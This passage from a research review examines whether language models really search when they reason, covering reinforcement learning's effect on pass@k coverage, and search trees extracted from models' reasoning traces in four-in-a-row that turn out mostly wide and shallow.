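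The researchers trained small models from scratch on Countdown and on hard Sudoku grids. The backtracking models learned from records of depth-first searches, including the mistakes, while the direct models learned only from correct solutions. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved by a model if it found the answer within its budget, which is fair for puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. At equal compute, the direct models did better on Countdown and the backtracking models did better on Sudoku.

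Part of the reason is that the puzzles differ in how many steps they take. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, so a direct attempt has a decent chance of being correct. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty squares, and one early mistake makes the whole grid wrong.

The training examples also limited the backtracking model on Countdown, because it learned to imitate a search program that solved only 57% of the puzzles. Making the model larger did not help. The direct model usually needed fewer than ten attempts, while the search program took far more wrong turns than that. The backtracking model caught up with the direct model when Qin and colleagues removed one step from each written search, so that the model had to do that step without writing it out.

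This is the clearest case of a system that searches and still falls below the baseline. The backtracking model's text is plainly a search, yet independent attempts from the direct model, which never backtracks, beat it. The direct model's success doesn't show how it chooses so well, because its coverage curve would rise whether it has good heuristics or its layers look a step or two ahead.

### What reinforcement learning adds

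The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models is itself a search, carried out during training by sampling attempts and verifying them. A model trained this way could solve in one attempt a problem that used to take fifty, without having learned to search. It would have distilled the results of the sampling, much as AlphaZero's network distills the results of its tree search.

Qin and colleagues saw this with their direct Countdown model. After reinforcement learning, it solved about two fifths of new puzzles on the first attempt, but before training it could already solve all of those within 64 attempts. Training also made its answers less varied, so further attempts helped much less than before.

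Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the same is true of reasoning models in general. They compared models before reinforcement learning, called base models, with the same models after it on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

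The curves can cross if, for example, training raises the success rate on one problem but eliminates rare successes on another.

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average coverage, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had reached correct final answers by luck. They read every attempt that ended in the right answer on 25 school arithmetic problems that a base model rarely solved, and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of the problems. They found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output did not close the gap. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised coverage at every number of attempts.

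Later results mostly agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its one-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage at 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 arithmetic problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that trained models also improve partly because they are more likely to finish their answer before they run out of tokens.

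*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disagrees. It argues that training rewards correct reasoning as well as correct answers, and that coverage can miss this because it counts a right answer however the model reached it. The objection is fair for mathematics problems with short answers, but the hand-checked solutions suggest that lucky guesses explain only a little of the base models' lead.

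*KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained to look up information, whose best result in two attempts was better than its base model's best in sixteen. The paper takes this as evidence of new ability, but sixteen attempts are too few to tell. For example, if training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 40%, the chance of at least one success is 64% in two attempts after training and 56% in sixteen attempts before it, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

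The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on when it starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a partly trained model improved both its one-attempt score and its coverage at 32 attempts. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered its coverage.

Ordinary training also has a simple reason to stay within what the base model can do. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a common method scores each attempt by

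(reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a small constant)

where the average and standard deviation come from the group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero and so is every score. The problem teaches the model nothing, however often it comes up. Cai and colleagues therefore showed their models a few worked solutions from a stronger model, for problems at the edge of their ability, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, average coverage at 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that reinforcement learning can take part in extending what a model solves, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher.

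"New ability" is also hard to define. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves the term for solving problems that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. But as Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible text some tiny probability would eventually solve every problem, so the definition needs a practical limit on the number of attempts. With such a limit, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues for standard training on mathematics and programming, at least in the fairly small models that outsiders can test.

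Reinforcement learning has most plausibly improved search itself in models that write long chains. Qin and colleagues applied it to their backtracking Countdown model, which then solved nearly 70% of new puzzles, more than the search program it had learned from. Its pattern of mistakes also became less like the program's. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeatedly retrained one of their graph models on its own successful routes. Over four rounds, its success rate on networks with three junctions rose from 21% to 92%. Its chains grew longer and began to include backtracking, which was absent from its original training examples.

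Reinforcement learning can raise one-attempt accuracy either by making a direct answer more likely or by improving a search that the model writes out. The direct Countdown model's coverage curve became flatter because training had made the first attempt more likely to find answers that previously took many samples, while the backtracking model improved at all budgets. Finding the reason for either change required the text of the attempts as well as the curves.

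## Search trees read out of reasoning traces in four-in-a-row

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Sixing Chen, Ji-An Li and colleagues measured both the returns to thinking and the content of the thinking in the same set of games. The game was four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, which van Opheusden and colleagues had used to estimate how far ahead people plan. A player may put a piece on any empty square. Chen and colleagues chose it partly because chess and Go appear so often in training data that a model might remember good moves instead of working them out. Even on this small board, the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, according to van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021).

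### From written reasoning to trees

The tournament had 27 entrants, some of them the same model at two effort settings. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. For 13 entrants, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders can see only summaries of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, which wrote 9,696 traces in 1,092 games.

GPT-5 converted each reasoning trace into a tree. For example, a trace might contain a possible move at row 2, column 4, the block this would force at row 1, column 3, and then row 0, column 3 as another idea. Its tree would have two first moves, with a reply under the first. GPT-5 was told to include only moves explicitly considered in the trace, since models also name squares when they are just reading the board.

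To check the trees GPT-5 extracted, a person drew trees by hand for 140 traces. Chen and colleagues scored each pair of trees by how many changes would turn one into the other, relative to the size of the larger tree. A score of 1 meant the trees were identical, and the average was 0.956. The two trees matched exactly in 75% of traces and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. Missing replies would be the most worrying error, because they would make a model's search look shallower than it was. GPT-5 missed a larger share of moves at the fourth ply (16%) than at the first (3%), but it also added more spurious moves there. Overall, it found 158 moves at the third ply or deeper, and the person found 164.

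### Wide trees and shallow ones

Entrants that wrote larger trees won more of their games, and this also held within model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The model mentioned at the outset was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its trees and win rate both grew when its effort setting went from medium to high, so by the behavioural sign alone it counts as searching.

The trees were mostly wide and shallow. The longest line in a tree averaged 1.78 plies across models, with individual models' averages ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. The hand-drawn trees contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so at least three quarters of the first moves had no reply written under them. People playing the same game search an estimated 4 to 6 plies deep, based on the moves they make.

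Chen and colleagues then predicted each model's win rate from both its breadth (the number of first moves it considered) and its depth. Breadth had a coefficient of 0.075 (*p* = 0.0025). Depth had a coefficient of −0.015 (*p* = 0.82), so it did not detectably improve the prediction once they controlled for breadth. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for depth is roughly −0.16 to 0.13, so its coefficient could still be larger than the one for breadth. Models that consider more moves may also be better players for other reasons.

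### Four rules for choosing a move

Chen and colleagues then compared four rules for choosing a move, to find out which parts of a tree the models used. All four rules score positions with the same heuristic, which counts each side's twos, threes and fours in a row and measures how close its pieces are to the centre. The heuristic's weights are fitted to each model's own moves.

- The full-tree rule scores the position at the end of each written line and carries the scores back by minimax.
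- The myopic rule scores the position straight after each first move and ignores everything below it.
- The discount rule gives each position (1 − γ) × its own score + γ × the value carried back from the moves below it. It becomes the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the full-tree rule when γ is 1.
- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move.

Each rule turns the values *V* into probabilities, with the chance of a move proportional to exp(*V*).

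In this example, which uses invented scores, a trace contains two possible first moves, A and B. Move A makes three in a row and scores 5. One written reply to A leads to a score of 4, and the other, a block that creates a threat, leads to 1. Move B scores 3, and its only written reply leads to 2. The trace omits a third legal move, C, which would score 4. The myopic rule favors A because 5 is higher than 3. The full-tree rule scores each move by the opponent's best written reply, so it favors B, which gets 2, over A, which gets 1 because of the block.

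| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-tree | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Myopic | 88% | 12% | – |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 62% | 38% | – |
| Full-tree | 27% | 73% | – |

If the model plays A on most turns like this one, the myopic rule fits it better. The myopic rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough usable turns. On 1,236 turns only the myopic rule picked the model's move, and on 512 turns only the full-tree rule did. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. Tree search had fitted better for people playing the same game.

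The fitting procedure can distinguish the two rules. Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves from each rule and fitted both rules to them. For 12 of the 13 models, the rule that had generated the moves fit them better in both cases.

But a poor heuristic could also make look-ahead seem useless. If its scores are wrong for the kinds of position that come up deeper in the tree, carrying them back will worsen the predictions even for a model that does use its deeper lines. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general heuristic, which has a separate weight for each combination of pieces that four squares in a line can hold. The myopic rule still fitted every model better than the full-tree rule. However, γ was no longer near zero in three cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.23) and GPT-OSS-120B at high (0.21) and medium (0.44) effort. So GPT-OSS, which gave the cleanest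 evidence that more thinking wins more games, seems to give its deeper lines some weight, but less at high effort, where it won more.

The general heuristic still just adds up lines of four squares. Two threats at once usually win, because the opponent can block only one. The heuristic can't represent this, although it is a large part of what looking ahead would reveal.

Another problem is that the full-tree rule compares lines of different lengths. If a trace contains a reply to move A but none to move B, the rule scores A with an extra enemy piece on the board. A model probably writes more replies to the move it is likely to play, so the rule may penalise that move because the model examined it further. The fitted weights account for whose turn it is, which should partly correct for this.

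The rules also have to fit all of a model's turns at once, so a model that looked ahead only in sharp positions could seem myopic on average. The 512 turns on which only the full-tree rule was right may include some in which a model did look ahead.

### Removing paragraphs from the trace

A rule can predict a model's moves even if the written reasoning has no influence on them. To test for this influence, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the first move it concerned and the depth of the moves it considered. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave each model its edited traces as its finished thinking, and had it answer immediately. A branch here means everything a trace says about one first move. The last column lists the results for the three models in order.

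| Paragraphs deleted | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and the largest branch for a move not chosen | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Final decision and the branch for the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that consider only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that consider only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

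The written reasoning clearly affects the move. Deleting everything about the chosen move often changed the answer, and restoring only the shallowest paragraphs almost always brought the original move back. The second row of the table is weak evidence either way, because removing a losing option shouldn't change the winner of a comparison. But the models still played the original move on 40% to 68% of turns when its whole branch was deleted. They may have found it from the opening paragraphs, which scan the board for threats, or without using the text at all.

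The experiment is weaker evidence that the deeper lines had no influence. In a paragraph that considers only a first move, the model may call the move strong because it looked ahead in another paragraph, which the researchers deleted. The model can then use that remaining judgment to answer without the deleted analysis.

Some evidence suggests that models read finished traces in this way. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct arithmetic reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters mostly repeated that answer, so their accuracy fell to zero or close to it. When the same kinds of model wrote their own reasoning, they had settled on the answer early in under 5% of cases, so the steps seem to matter while the model is writing them. Larger models repeated the wrong answer less often, and one with 32 billion parameters did so only about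 1% of the time. The four-in-a-row models are mostly much larger than that, and Chen and colleagues always deleted the final decision, so they avoided the worst of the problem. But the verdicts within each branch could remain. A better test would make the kind of edit suggested earlier for reasoning models to a deeper line, before the model writes its verdict.

### Moves chosen before the text shows them

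A model may also choose its move in its layers at the start and write the look-ahead afterwards. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of early decision in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which both played in the four-in-a-row tournament. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations partway through a trace. On multiple-choice questions that mostly needed recall, the probes could predict the answer well before another language model could do so from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text-reading model improved at much more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. If four-in-a-row is like the recall questions for these models, much of the written look-ahead could play no part in choosing the move.

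However, a successful probe doesn't prove that the model has decided on an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes a signal for the final answer from a signal for what the model is about to write, and a probe could be picking up either.

Cutting the trace short avoids probes altogether. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped three other models after each sentence and made them answer. On mathematics, logic and science questions, confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average around the middle of the trace. Later sentences barely changed it, even when the model was apparently rechecking its work. Before the jump, some traces passed through one or more confident answers that the model later dropped, so the earlier reasoning did make a difference. (The researchers had kept only traces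 in which thinking raised the model's confidence substantially.)

The same method would suit four-in-a-row well. If a model changed its preferred move just after writing out a damaging reply to it, the model would be acting on look-ahead, whatever the myopic rule predicted about its moves overall. Chen and colleagues did not try this.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models to reason and then choose the best move at tic-tac-toe, a similar but much simpler game than four-in-a-row. The best model got about three quarters of positions right. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, models picked corresponding moves only about 57% of the time. A player that worked out the consequences of its moves would value such boards identically, although it might still choose differently between equally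 good moves. The models' activations clearly showed whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, but showed forks and forced wins only weakly. These results fit the idea that a model can learn to write reasoning and then play fairly well without much look-ahead, though the models tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### A search one move deep

If the myopic rule is right, a model that follows it is still searching one ply deep, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess player does, but it generates its own list of options. This also fits the finding that breadth predicts wins. It would then be correct to infer search from GPT-OSS's rising curve, even though the model was not calculating further ahead.

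People seem to do something similar when a game is new to them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simulated player looking one move ahead was a better match than one that looked further ahead for people's judgements of how fun a game would be.

A one-ply search can also get some of the benefit of a deeper one from its heuristic. If the opponent has three in a row with an open end after the model moves, the opponent can win on the next turn. A model that weights this pattern heavily will block it without searching ahead to the winning reply. In the fitted myopic rule, models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats relative to their own won more games.

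Ignoring the deeper lines may be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's representation of the board may become less reliable the further ahead it looks, in which case acting on those lines could make its play worse. Deeper minimax search worsened play in Nau's games, where the evaluations were unreliable.

The closest parallel to this study is *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which uses Go problems in which the player has to save or kill a group of stones. *TsuGO* also converted traces into trees, and found that models sometimes lost track of the board. The reasoning models' trees averaged about three to five levels, counting the verdict at the end of a line as a level, so models can write deeper trees when a task calls for it. Depth and width mattered less than how much of the tree lay under the right first move. Part of that result is almost automatic, because a model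 that has found the right move will write more about it.

Much of the difficulty was in finding the right move to examine. On the easy problems, Kimi-K2.5 chose correctly 52.0% of the time from a list of four moves, but only 27.8% without a list. Bai and colleagues did not test whether the deeper parts of a tree changed the answer. No other team appears to have tested this outside four-in-a-row either, so the evidence that models write out look-ahead without using it still comes mainly from that game.
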